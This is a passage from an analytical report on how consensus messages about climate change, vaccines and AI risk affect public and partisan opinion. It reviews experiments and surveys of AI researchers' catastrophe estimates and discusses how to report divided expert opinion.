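| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

When measured on a similar scale, the effects on belief and worry are real but small, and they are close in size across the studies. The 27-country test found weak evidence that the message had no effect on support for action. Two earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, also found a large effect on people's estimates of expert agreement and effects of only about 0.1 on beliefs and worry.

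The large effect at the first link calls for some caution, because people who have just read "97%" can repeat the number a few minutes later without thinking much about it. Their own beliefs about the climate are a better sign of whether the message persuaded them.

The 27-country test also included a longer message, which added that 88% of experts agree that climate change is a crisis. It did not increase worry, support for action or belief in a crisis any more than the 97% message did. Participants had already estimated this agreement at 84% on average, so the message had little to correct. The researchers also suggest that 88% may be too low to convince people.

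The later links in the model's causal chain are also less certain than the first. The researchers assigned the message at random, but they did not separately vary people's beliefs or worry. Worry and support for action may rise together because both reflect a general concern about the environment, without one causing the other. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that only further experiments could settle the causal order.

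### What changes among conservatives

In the 2015 study, Republicans raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than Democrats did. In the replication, conservatives raised their estimates more than liberals did, from a lower starting average (62%, compared with 76%). The 27-country test found a similar but weaker pattern among people on the right, and people who distrusted climate scientists also raised their estimates more than those who trusted them.

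People on the right started with lower estimates, which left them more room to move, so their larger shift does not mean that they are more open to the message. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports that when a left-leaning and a right-leaning person both start at 75%, the left-leaning person is likely to move more.

A consensus message narrows the gap in what people think scientists believe, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap in what they believe themselves. In the replication, the message affected conservatives' and liberals' estimates of scientific agreement differently, but its effects on belief, worry and support for action did not differ reliably between the two groups, as one would expect if people update in parallel from different starting points.

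Although large, the replication could not rule out modest differences between conservatives and liberals in the message's effect. With about 2,260 conservatives and 1,570 liberals, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.18 standard deviations or more. That is larger than the message's average effect on the belief that warming is happening, which was 0.14 standard deviations. Van der Linden and colleagues found that the extra movement among conservatives had statistically significant but tiny indirect effects on belief and support.

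By the 2015 estimates, narrowing the gap in perceived agreement might do little to narrow the gaps in belief and support for action. If a message completely closed the 14-point gap in perceived agreement between conservatives and liberals, their gap in belief that climate change is happening would shrink by about 1.7 points out of 100, their gap in belief that humans cause it by 2.1, and their gap in support for action by 0.6. By comparison, the worldview groups in Kahan's 2012 survey were more than 40 points apart in how dangerous they thought climate change was, when their ratings are converted to a 100-point scale.

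In some experiments, stating the consensus did narrow the gap. Van der Linden and colleagues cite two in which a consensus message removed the link between support for free markets and doubt about climate change. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* says that such information reduced partisan polarization in several cases. In at least one experiment, however, the message backfired among conservatives. The most recent meta-analyses found that political ideology made no difference to the effect. A consensus message from a neutral source is therefore unlikely to drive the parties apart, but there is little reason to expect it to bring them much closer together.

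### Kahan's objection

Kahan's main objection is that consensus messaging had already failed in what he calls a ten-year trial outside the laboratory. *Climate-Science Communication and The Measurement Problem* (2015) counts at least six studies between 2004 and 2013 that measured agreement among climate scientists. Al Gore featured the first in his film *An Inconvenient Truth*, and his advocacy group featured scientific agreement prominently in a $300 million campaign. Between 2005 and May 2013, major news sources referred to a scientific consensus on warming more than 6,000 times. Over the same decade, the share of Americans who told Gallup that human activity was the main cause of warming hardly changed.

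He also argues that, outside the laboratory, people in those years were likely to see a different message from the one in the experiments, something like the videos made by the advocacy group Organizing for Action. These showed President Obama shaking his fist as he said "Ninety-seven percent of scientists", then named a Republican member of Congress as a climate change denier who was "radical and dangerous". A Republican viewer would learn from this mainly that the 97% figure was associated with the other side. In a blog post, *They’ve already gotten the memo!*, Kahan says that such partisan campaigns make the problem worse.

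Kahan also argues that most people already know what climate scientists think. He gave Americans a climate science test in which most questions asked what climate scientists believe. People who accepted that humans were warming the planet scored no better than people who did not. He thinks the usual survey question about warming measures which side people are on more than what they know.

But someone can correctly answer that climate scientists blame carbon dioxide without knowing how many of them do, and might suppose that a third disagree. According to van der Linden and colleagues, only 12% of Americans in April 2014 put agreement at 90% or higher, so ten years of publicity had evidently not taught most of the public how widely climate scientists agree.

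Their explanation is that opponents were campaigning too. In 2002, the political strategist Frank Luntz advised his side to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". He expected the public to change its mind about warming if people came to think scientists had settled the question. In later experiments, misinformation shown alongside a consensus message could cancel the message's effect. Van der Linden and colleagues also point to surveys in which people's estimates of scientific agreement and belief in human-caused warming had risen since 2010, while polarization on both had fallen. This only partly answers Kahan, because poll trends, whether rising or flat, can't prove whether the message worked.

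The flat line in Kahan's chart is also weaker evidence than it looks. The experiments suggest one message changes belief by about 0.1 standard deviations, or about four percentage points on a question that divides people evenly. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. If part of the effect fades and opponents offset some of the rest, a yearly poll could easily miss it. Kahan's evidence does rule out a large and lasting effect of the campaigns as people ran them.

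Kahan thinks the campaigns failed because they led Republicans to associate the figure with the other side, while his critics think rival messages drowned it out. In both accounts, a campaign that one party adopts and the other fights will achieve little. They disagree about whether a better messenger could make it work. Van der Linden and colleagues argue that scientists' opinions don't threaten anyone's identity, and that conservatives would probably be even more receptive if they heard about the agreement from a fellow conservative. Endorsements by Republican politicians did make Republicans more willing to get a Covid-19 vaccine, which gives this idea some support.

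### Doctors and vaccines

The vaccine studies have produced larger effects than the climate studies, though the first vaccine study was small. Van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015), in *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, recruited 206 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. Most saw a pie chart with the statement that 90% of medical scientists agreed that vaccines were safe, that all parents should be required to vaccinate their children, or both. The other 43 saw no chart.

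People who saw a chart estimated expert agreement on vaccine safety at 90%, compared with 84% in the control group. On seven-point scales, they scored 0.9 points lower than the control group on belief in the discredited link between vaccines and autism, 0.6 points lower on concern about vaccines, and 0.6 points higher on support for vaccines. Support rose by 0.44 standard deviations, about nine times as much as support for climate action in the replication.

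Such a large result from so few people is probably an overestimate. The researchers did not measure opinions beforehand, so the control group may have been more skeptical of vaccines from the start. They found no difference in effect between liberals, moderates and conservatives. But with only 43 people in the control group, even a comparison between two equal political groups could reliably detect only a difference of nearly one standard deviation or more. A later set of studies, run in December 2021 when many Europeans were refusing Covid-19 vaccines, is more discouraging. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports that people who perceived more scientific agreement were more supportive of vaccination, but it reports no evidence that perceiving agreement caused the support.

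The best evidence for consensus messages comes from the Czech Republic. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) reports a February 2021 survey of 9,650 doctors, conducted through the national medical association, which every Czech doctor must join. Of these doctors, 89% trusted the approved vaccines and 90% had received one or intended to. But in a sample of 2,101 adults from the general public, the average guess was that 61% of doctors trusted the vaccines, and the most common guess was 50%.

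In March 2021, the researchers showed half of these adults three charts of the doctors' answers. They then surveyed everyone 11 more times by the end of November. Two weeks after seeing the charts, people's estimates of doctors' trust and willingness to get vaccinated were five to six percentage points higher than the control group's. From July, when every adult could get a vaccine, people who had seen the charts were about four points more likely to have had at least one dose. The difference lasted until November and amounted to between 13% and 16% of the people who would otherwise have remained unvaccinated.

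The result is convincing because it concerns what people did rather than what they said they would do. The researchers checked people's reports against a second survey by a different company and official vaccination certificates. The size of the effect is less certain. It was 3.5 or 4.4 points, depending on which characteristics the researchers adjusted for, and the margin of error for the lower estimate runs from under half a point to almost seven points.

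It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to an American dispute, since Bartoš and colleagues did not report results by party. The average Czech guess about doctors' trust in the vaccine was 28 points too low, about as far off as the average American estimate of agreement among climate scientists, which was about 67%, or 30 points too low. But getting vaccinated is a personal decision, so by Kahan's reasoning group loyalty should interfere with it less than with beliefs about the climate or human extinction.

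### Agreement about AI

The closest test so far for AI concerns its benefits to society rather than its risks. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, published online in February 2026, applies the gateway belief model in two preregistered experiments. The consensus messages made people think that scientists agreed more, which led to more favorable beliefs and more hope. These in turn increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it.

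The message worked more through beliefs among people who doubted that scientists could work together effectively, and more through hope among people who were confident that they could.

The increase in support was indirect, through perceived agreement and then through beliefs or hope. An indirect effect can be statistically significant even when people who saw a message are no more supportive overall than people who did not, so it is weaker evidence of persuasion than a difference in support between the two groups.

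The experiments do not show that agreement about a danger would persuade people, because expert opinion may affect hope and worry differently. Americans who respect scientific authority tend to see more benefit in AI but no more risk. A message that scientists expect AI to do good would confirm what they already think, while a warning would challenge it. The reverse might be true of people who distrust AI scientists, since they already suspect AI will have unintended consequences.

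In early 2025, Americans' opinions of AI scientists depended far less on political ideology than their opinions of climate scientists did. If that is still roughly true, Republicans have less reason to dismiss a claim of expert agreement because of its source when it concerns AI than when it concerns the climate. But Democrats are now the more worried party, so a statement that most AI experts see a serious danger may sound like a Democratic talking point. President Trump's resistance to slowing AI development and the industry's spending on elections also suggest that any large campaign to publicize expert agreement would face organized opposition.

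A campaign would also need a high and accurate figure, and AI experts may not agree as widely as climate scientists do. The Czech message had no systematic effect on people who had overestimated doctors' trust in the vaccines. Similarly, someone who assumes that nearly all AI researchers fear a catastrophe would have no reason to worry more after learning that the true share was lower.

Even if a consensus message worked as well for AI as such messages have for climate change, it would have little effect on the partisan gap. Suppose that only Republicans saw the message and that it moved them by 0.1 standard deviations. The share of Republicans who consider the risks of AI "very serious" would rise from 29%, the figure in September 2026, to between 32% and 33%. That would narrow the 24-point gap by less than four points. If both parties saw the message and responded equally, the gap would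 hardly change.

One experiment on AI could test both sides of the climate dispute. Researchers could tell one group what share of AI researchers accept a specific risk claim, such as that AI systems may escape human control. A second group could read the same figure in a quotation from a Democratic senator, a third in a quotation from a Republican senator, and a fourth could read nothing. Everyone would then estimate how many AI researchers agree, before saying how likely they think the harm is, how much they worry about it and what they want the government to do.

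Comparing the parties reliably could take tens of thousands of participants, as it could in a repeat of the 2024 speeches about jobs. If the figure persuaded Republicans when it came from a neutral source but not when a Democratic senator quoted it, Kahan's explanation of why the climate campaigns failed and his critics' claim that the figure itself can persuade would both be right.

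## How to report divided expert opinion, and whether it helps

Climate communicators can cite a single figure, 97%, while AI researchers have no comparable agreement on the chance of catastrophe. Most accept that advanced AI could do enormous harm, but their estimates of the likelihood range from almost zero to near certainty. An honest report has to include that disagreement, and some ways of presenting it mislead readers more than others.

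### Agreement that there is a risk, disagreement about its size

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It published the latest in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, one question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the average was 18% because some people gave very high figures. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

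The same researchers were evenly split on the pace of AI development. Asked which global pace would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, who were asked whether they agreed with nine statements. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. A danger can deserve attention and still be exaggerated, but a journalist who quoted only one figure would give a very different picture from one who quoted the other.

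Field found that the answers clustered into two outlooks. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and could always be switched off. Others saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The people who worried least also knew least about AI safety theory. Sixty-three percent of the sample had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

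Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining such concepts. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the link between knowledge and worry doesn't show that knowing more makes people worry. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship program that Field belonged to.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no additional measures against it. On average, they put that chance at 10% or more for 18 of the risks. Among the five most severe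 risks, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, had the highest figure, 21.5%. The experts estimated that cost-effective precautions would leave five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

These averages don't show how far the experts disagreed. The margin of error around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the precision of the panel's average, not the spread of its members' answers. Part of the agreement may come from the method, because people who see that they are outliers may move toward the group. Saeri and colleagues see an advantage in this, since some disagreements come from misread definitions and disappear once people compare their reasoning.

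A catastrophe in this study meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the collapse of democratic norms. Someone who expected an expensive cyberattack could therefore give a high figure without expecting anyone to die. Because this definition is much broader than extinction, the study's figures don't conflict with the forecasting tournament estimate, cited by Saeri and colleagues, of a roughly 3% chance that AI causes extinction this century.

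NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* simplified the result, reporting that the experts saw "a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm from AI within five years. The panel had given separate figures for 24 risks, one of which was 21.5%, so its implied chance of at least one catastrophe must be at least 21.5%. The panel's answers don't imply the roughly 85% chance that 18 independent risks of 10% each would produce (1 − 0.9¹⁸), because the risks overlap heavily.

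Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes in the definitions could push a risk above or below it. On the study's public website, however, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* makes the same figure an argument for action by noting that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

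### How the question shapes the answer

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the third AI Impacts survey, from 2023, for asking respondents for the probability of extinction. Someone who has never considered the question will probably not answer zero and may choose a small round number.

The survey itself partly supports this objection. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported answers from 2,778 researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster was 5% when the question mentioned future AI advances in general, but 10% when it mentioned humans being unable to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause a disaster, so the narrower question should not have produced the higher figure. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. According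 to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, between 41% and 51% of the researchers gave a chance of about 10%, depending on the wording. The share was 38% for a differently structured question about how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be.

Forecasts of progress are even more sensitive to wording. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave even odds that every occupation would be automated by 2098, 56 years later, although the two events sound almost the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

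O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) go further in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, arguing that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they could see the future and hides the variety of their views. They also note that the group behind the survey focuses on existential risk. In their own survey, conducted in summer 2024, 4,260 AI researchers described in their own words the one thing about AI that worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk.

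Asking an open-ended question also affects the answers. The most common worry, malicious use, accounted for just 10.6%. O'Donovan and colleagues also put worries about "alignment and control" in a separate category, which had 4%. A researcher who feared that nobody could control future AI systems might have been counted in either group. Someone who sees a 10% chance of human extinction in the distant future could reasonably be more worried about fraud this year.

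In its *FAQ*, written before the latest results came out, AI Impacts says that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the surveys are, and attributes some of them to its own terse descriptions. The critics have shown that nobody should quote a figure like 10% as a measurement, but not that researchers consider the danger negligible. Under every wording in 2023, more than a third gave at least a 10% chance of a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, accepts both points. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but that 10% seems "not an unreasonable estimate".

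### Who counts as an expert

Much of the disagreement depends on whom researchers ask.

| People asked | How they were chosen | What they answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,489 researchers (AI Impacts, 2024) | Published in 2023 in one of six leading AI conferences or journals | Half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparable disaster |
| 4,260 researchers (O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024) | Posted a paper on AI online between 2020 and early 2024 | 3% named existential risk as their main worry |
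| 272 experts (Saeri and colleagues, 2025) | Work on AI risk, safety, governance or policy | 21.5% average chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 |
| 111 experts (Field, 2025) | Mostly academics in machine learning | 43% thought catastrophic risks overstated |

People who publish at AI conferences and AI safety researchers both have relevant expertise, but there are reasons to doubt each group's judgment of catastrophic risk. People who publish at AI conferences know how the systems work, but many have never studied how they could cause a catastrophe. In Field's survey, 70% of academics had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Safety researchers have studied the question, but many chose the field because they were already worried. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.57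 for people in industry.

Employees of the leading companies see the most advanced systems first. They are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts survey, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences it samples. They also have money at stake. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade Research acknowledges that the group is not representative, since it found people through its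 own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

Most people also ignore invitations to expert surveys. About 10% answered the AI Impacts and Field surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the survey, and only about 5% of those invited finished it. If worried researchers are more likely to respond, the surveys overstate worry. The review of forecasting methods raises the possibility that enthusiasts are more likely to respond instead. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

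The public often gets estimates of AI risk from one person instead of a survey. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributed the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed the period to "this decade". Readers who saw only the summary would have thought that several researchers agreed on the estimate and that the danger was closer.

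### What the signers of joint statements agreed to

Joint statements avoid these problems by asking people to endorse a sentence. The most famous is the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Its signers included OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Daniela Amodei, and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor.

The signatories agreed that the risk deserves priority, but not on its probability, its timing or what governments should do. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 90% could sign, and so could someone who thinks it is 1%, because a 1% chance of losing everyone is still terrible. This breadth let rivals sign the same text, but it also limits what anyone can conclude from their signatures.

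Campaigners sometimes draw stronger conclusions about what experts agree on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus" among experts that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat that should be addressed. It cites the 2023 statement, estimates by Bengio (20%) and Anthropic's Dario Amodei (10% to 25%), and the finding that 38% of surveyed researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The claim is fair if "significant threat" means one worth acting on. But 62% of the surveyed researchers gave less than a 10% chance, and Amodei's estimate was for something going catastrophically wrong for civilization, which need not mean extinction.

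The *International AI Safety Report* is a jointly agreed summary of the evidence that includes experts' disagreements. The January 2025 edition said that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. A reporter can accurately write that more than 100 experts contributed to an assessment that takes loss of control seriously, but it would be false to write that "more than 100 experts warn that AI will escape human control."

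### False balance and the weight of evidence

Journalists traditionally try to be fair by quoting both sides. This creates false balance when they give two claims similar prominence although the evidence overwhelmingly favors one. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined coverage of climate change in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, although most climate scientists had concluded that humans were contributing to it.

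In *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting* (2005), Sharon Dunwoody, a scholar of science journalism, proposed that reporters who describe competing claims should also tell readers where most of the evidence and expert opinion lie. Reporters need to find out how the experts are divided, but they don't have to judge for themselves who is right. Christopher Clarke, who had studied newspaper coverage of the supposed link between vaccines and autism, tested the idea with colleagues in several experiments.

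Dixon and Clarke first measured the harm of false balance in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013). They randomly assigned 327 people to read an article with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, an article with only one side, or an unrelated article. Readers of the balanced article were more likely to think that experts were divided, which appeared to explain why they were also less certain that vaccines don't cause autism.

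*Including "Evidentiary Balance" in News Media Coverage of Vaccine Risk* (2015), by Clarke, Dixon and colleagues, tested articles that described both sides and made clear where the evidence lay. These articles affected how certain readers were that vaccines are safe, again by changing their sense of whether scientists were divided. *The Influence of Weight-of-Evidence Messages on (Vaccine) Attitudes* (2015) had less clear-cut results. Its 181 participants became more certain that there was no link whether or not their article included the weight of evidence, and the message improved attitudes to vaccines only indirectly, by reducing uncertainty.

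Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty*, tested articles that told readers how expert opinion was divided among competing claims. These articles reduced but did not eliminate the uncertainty that conflicting claims create.

None of these experiments was designed to compare Democrats with Republicans. Clarke and colleagues found that deference to science, a trait that might matter here, changed the effects under some conditions. The results show that telling readers how experts are divided can correct a false impression, but they don't show that it works equally well in both parties.

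The method also works only for claims that most of the evidence supports. Some claims about AI risk meet that condition, such as the claim that criminals use AI for fraud, and an article that gave equal weight to a fraud investigator and someone who denied this would be misleading. The evidence on extinction consists largely of arguments about systems that don't yet exist, so reporters can't say that most of it points one way. They can only report how expert opinion is divided.

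A debate between two extremes also misleads. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. A program that invited only these two would give each a fair hearing but leave out the many researchers who put the chance between 1% and 50%.

### When experts only partly agree

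Three studies from other fields suggest how the public might respond when experts disagree. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment on Americans in which even modest dissent among scientists lowered support for environmental regulation. Its main result concerns the public as a whole, not differences between the parties.

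Chinn, Lane and Hart (2018), in *In consensus we trust?*, varied the percentage of scientists said to agree. Higher percentages made people think the science was more certain, and on non-political issues this went with more personal agreement and more support for related policies. Chinn and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that people with little trust in science did not treat higher percentages as a sign of more certainty. The results depended on whether the issue was political, which is similar to, but not the same as, depending on people's party.

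Economists are the closest case to party politics, because many of their conclusions conflict with what one party's supporters want. For *Economists and Public Opinion*, Johnston and Ballard (2016) told Americans what most economists thought about several policies. People moved toward the economists' view on technical questions, but moved less on issues with strong symbolic meaning, which are often the ones parties fight over.

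In 2024, most people would have treated the chance of losing control of AI as a technical question, on which experts have considerable influence. By the autumn of 2026, this had probably changed, and an expert's answer was more likely to sound like a political position. Whether experts still have the same influence is unknown.

### One survey presented in four ways

An expert distribution gives the spread of expert judgments, including the median and the minority views. The latest AI Impacts survey shows how much this adds, because reporters can accurately describe the same 1,489 answers in several ways.

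| Presentation | Example | What it invites a reader to think |
|---|---|---|
| Median | "AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 10%" | The profession has calculated a risk and agrees on it |
| Share above a cutoff | "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of such a disaster" | Half the profession is alarmed |
| Range | "Estimates run from under 10% for about half of researchers to 25% or more for about a quarter" | Experts disagree, and perhaps nobody knows |
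| Chart | Three bars, with 49% of researchers under 10%, 25% from 10% up to 25%, and 26% at 25% or more | Low estimates are the most common, but high ones are not rare |

The median is easy to remember, but it doesn't show how much researchers disagree, and it can jump when hardly anyone has changed their mind. Suppose that 51 of 100 researchers say 5% and the other 49 say 10%, so the median is 5%. If two people then switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, while the average rises by only a tenth of a point. Something like this may have happened in the real survey, where the median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 but the average rose only from 16% to 18%. A headline that researchers now consider the danger twice as great would be misleading, even though the median did double.

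The share of respondents above a cutoff depends on where the cutoff falls, and people tend to answer such questions with round numbers. "At least 10%" includes everyone who answered exactly 10%. Since the median was 10%, at most half can have given a higher figure, and the true share may be much smaller. Changing "at least 10%" to "more than 10%" therefore changes the result. Moving the cutoff from 10% to 25% also changes the headline figure from half to a quarter.

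A range conveys disagreement, but readers may not know how many people hold each view. A range from the lowest answer to the highest would probably stretch from about zero to nearly 100%, because a survey of more than a thousand people nearly always includes someone at each end. Readers would learn little more from it than from a debate between LeCun and Yampolskiy.

The chart gives the most information, but it can mislead because its bars cover 10, 15 and 75 percentage points. The last bar combines people who see a one-in-four chance of disaster with people who consider it almost certain. Narrower ranges would fix this. In its summary of the 2023 round, AI Impacts drew individual researchers' forecasts of machine intelligence as thin lines, which let readers see how much the forecasts varied around the overall result.

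Even a good chart doesn't show why experts disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives forecasters' reasons for some of its questions. Forecasters who expected early government restrictions on AI models noted that Anthropic had withheld one of its own models as too dangerous. Those who expected restrictions later argued that companies' voluntary restraint made government action less necessary. Readers can judge these reasons, whereas few people can judge whether 10% is a better estimate than 5%.

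### Whether showing the spread helps

Supporters of reporting the full range of expert opinion expect it to earn trust. If a campaigner says that experts agree about extinction risk, an opponent will probably name a famous expert who disagrees, and people who learn of the disagreement that way may doubt the campaigner's next claim. With AI this is nearly certain, because the experts argue in public.

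The evidence suggests that admitting uncertainty need not reduce trust much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that giving a numerical range around a figure lowered trust in it only slightly, while describing the uncertainty in words lowered trust more. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that error ranges and probabilities usually had neutral or positive effects, but reports of disagreement among scientists tended to have negative ones. The uncertainty about AI catastrophe is largely disagreement among experts. Presenting their views as a distribution might make the disagreement look more like a margin of error, but this is a guess.

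The opposing worry is that reporting the full range of expert opinion lets each side choose the experts it agrees with. In the 2011 experiment by Kahan and his colleagues, people were more likely to recognize a scientist as an expert when his conclusion suited their values. If people saw the full AI Impacts results, a Democrat worried about AI could cite the quarter of researchers who see at least a 25% chance of disaster, while an unworried Republican could cite the half who see less than a 10% chance.

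Reading about the same survey could narrow or widen the partisan gap, depending on which figures people remember. Suppose a Republican thinks there is a 2% chance of disaster and a Democrat thinks there is a 30% chance. After reading about the survey, each forms a new estimate that gives three-quarters of the weight to their old view and one-quarter to what they read. If both use the median of 10%, the Republican rises to 4% and the Democrat falls to 25%, so the gap shrinks from 28 points to 21. If the Republican instead remembers only experts who said 1%, and the Democrat only those who said 40%, they end up at about 2% and 33%, and the gap grows to about 31 points.

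A median expert estimate that lies between the two parties' estimates can move them toward each other. A one-sided warning leaves the gap about as wide when both parties shift by similar amounts in the same direction. The median would narrow the gap partly by reassuring Democrats, which a campaigner may not want.

Readers shown a spread of expert opinion could pick the views that suit them and move further apart. Replications of the death penalty experiment make this less likely, because mixed evidence did not measurably drive people apart in those studies. Readers can also pick an expert from a televised debate, which doesn't show how many others share that expert's view. The danger of selective reading is therefore a weak argument for hiding the spread, but a good reason to report the median with it.

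So far, tests on AI have covered only parts of this question. Battiston and colleagues tested a balanced speech that presented the future of work as uncertain, but the speaker was an invented politician who cited no experts. The 2026 experiments on socially beneficial AI told people that scientists agreed, not how much they disagreed. Field randomly gave experts one of four texts, three of them warnings about technology, and asked about their beliefs before and after, but this tested arguments on specialists rather than the public. None of these studies showed Democrats and Republicans how widely AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe vary.

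## Whether the pattern holds outside the United States

American surveys can't easily separate the influence of party leaders from that of deeper values, because most liberals listen to Democratic leaders and most conservatives to Republican ones. Other countries face the same technology but have different parties. If leaders create the divide over AI, it should be weak where parties have not taken opposing sides, whereas if worldview creates it, left and right should differ in much the same way everywhere.

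### Germany and Italy

Battiston and colleagues ran their experiment with the invented politician in Germany and Italy as well as the United States. To measure how much real politicians said about AI, they also used keyword lists to sort by topic the main parties' latest election programs and party leaders' Facebook posts from 2020 onward. AI and automation took up very little of this material in any of the three countries.

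This method probably undercounts AI somewhat, because a post about AI and jobs would count as a post about the economy if it used more words about the economy. The Italian programs date from the 2022 election, before the release of ChatGPT. But leaders of the smaller parties, including the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), also gave AI little emphasis.

Battiston and colleagues describe their results as similar in all three countries, with no significant difference between them. The table shows how each speech changed the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene on AI.

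| Speech | United States | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.3 points | +2.7 | +10.8 |
| Balanced | +2.8 | +0.3 | +8.5 |
| Optimistic | −5.7 | −2.4 | +0.4 |

None of the effects in Germany was statistically significant. The pessimistic speech's effect was four times as large in Italy as in Germany, but even that difference could be due to chance, because three speeches, three pairs of countries and nine outcomes allow 81 such comparisons.

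The researchers found no significant difference by ideology, but they combined the three countries when they compared left, center and right, so this finding is less informative about Germany and Italy than it seems. If the pessimistic speech had persuaded the German left more than the German right, and the Italian right more than the Italian left, the two differences could have canceled out.

The bigger problem is that American parties had hardly taken sides on AI in 2024 either. A theory about leaders therefore predicts no divide in any of the three countries, but so does the view that people with different starting points respond similarly to the same message. The experiment would have tested these ideas better if the parties in one country had already been fighting over AI.

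Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties kept quiet because a politician who raised the subject might lose potential activists. In their study, people who read the optimistic or the balanced speech were about three points less willing to sign any petition about AI than people who read nothing. The incentives may have changed since then. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reported a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That put AI ahead of immigration, a subject on which many European parties campaign.

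### Britain

*Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the British Social Attitudes survey, compared the most left-wing third of the public with the most right-wing third, about 1,080 people in each group. Respondents rated how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI, and said which specific harms worried them. The researchers subtracted concern from benefit to get a score between −3 and 3.

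| Use of AI | Benefit minus concern (left / right) | Worried about job losses (left / right) | Worried about discrimination (left / right) |
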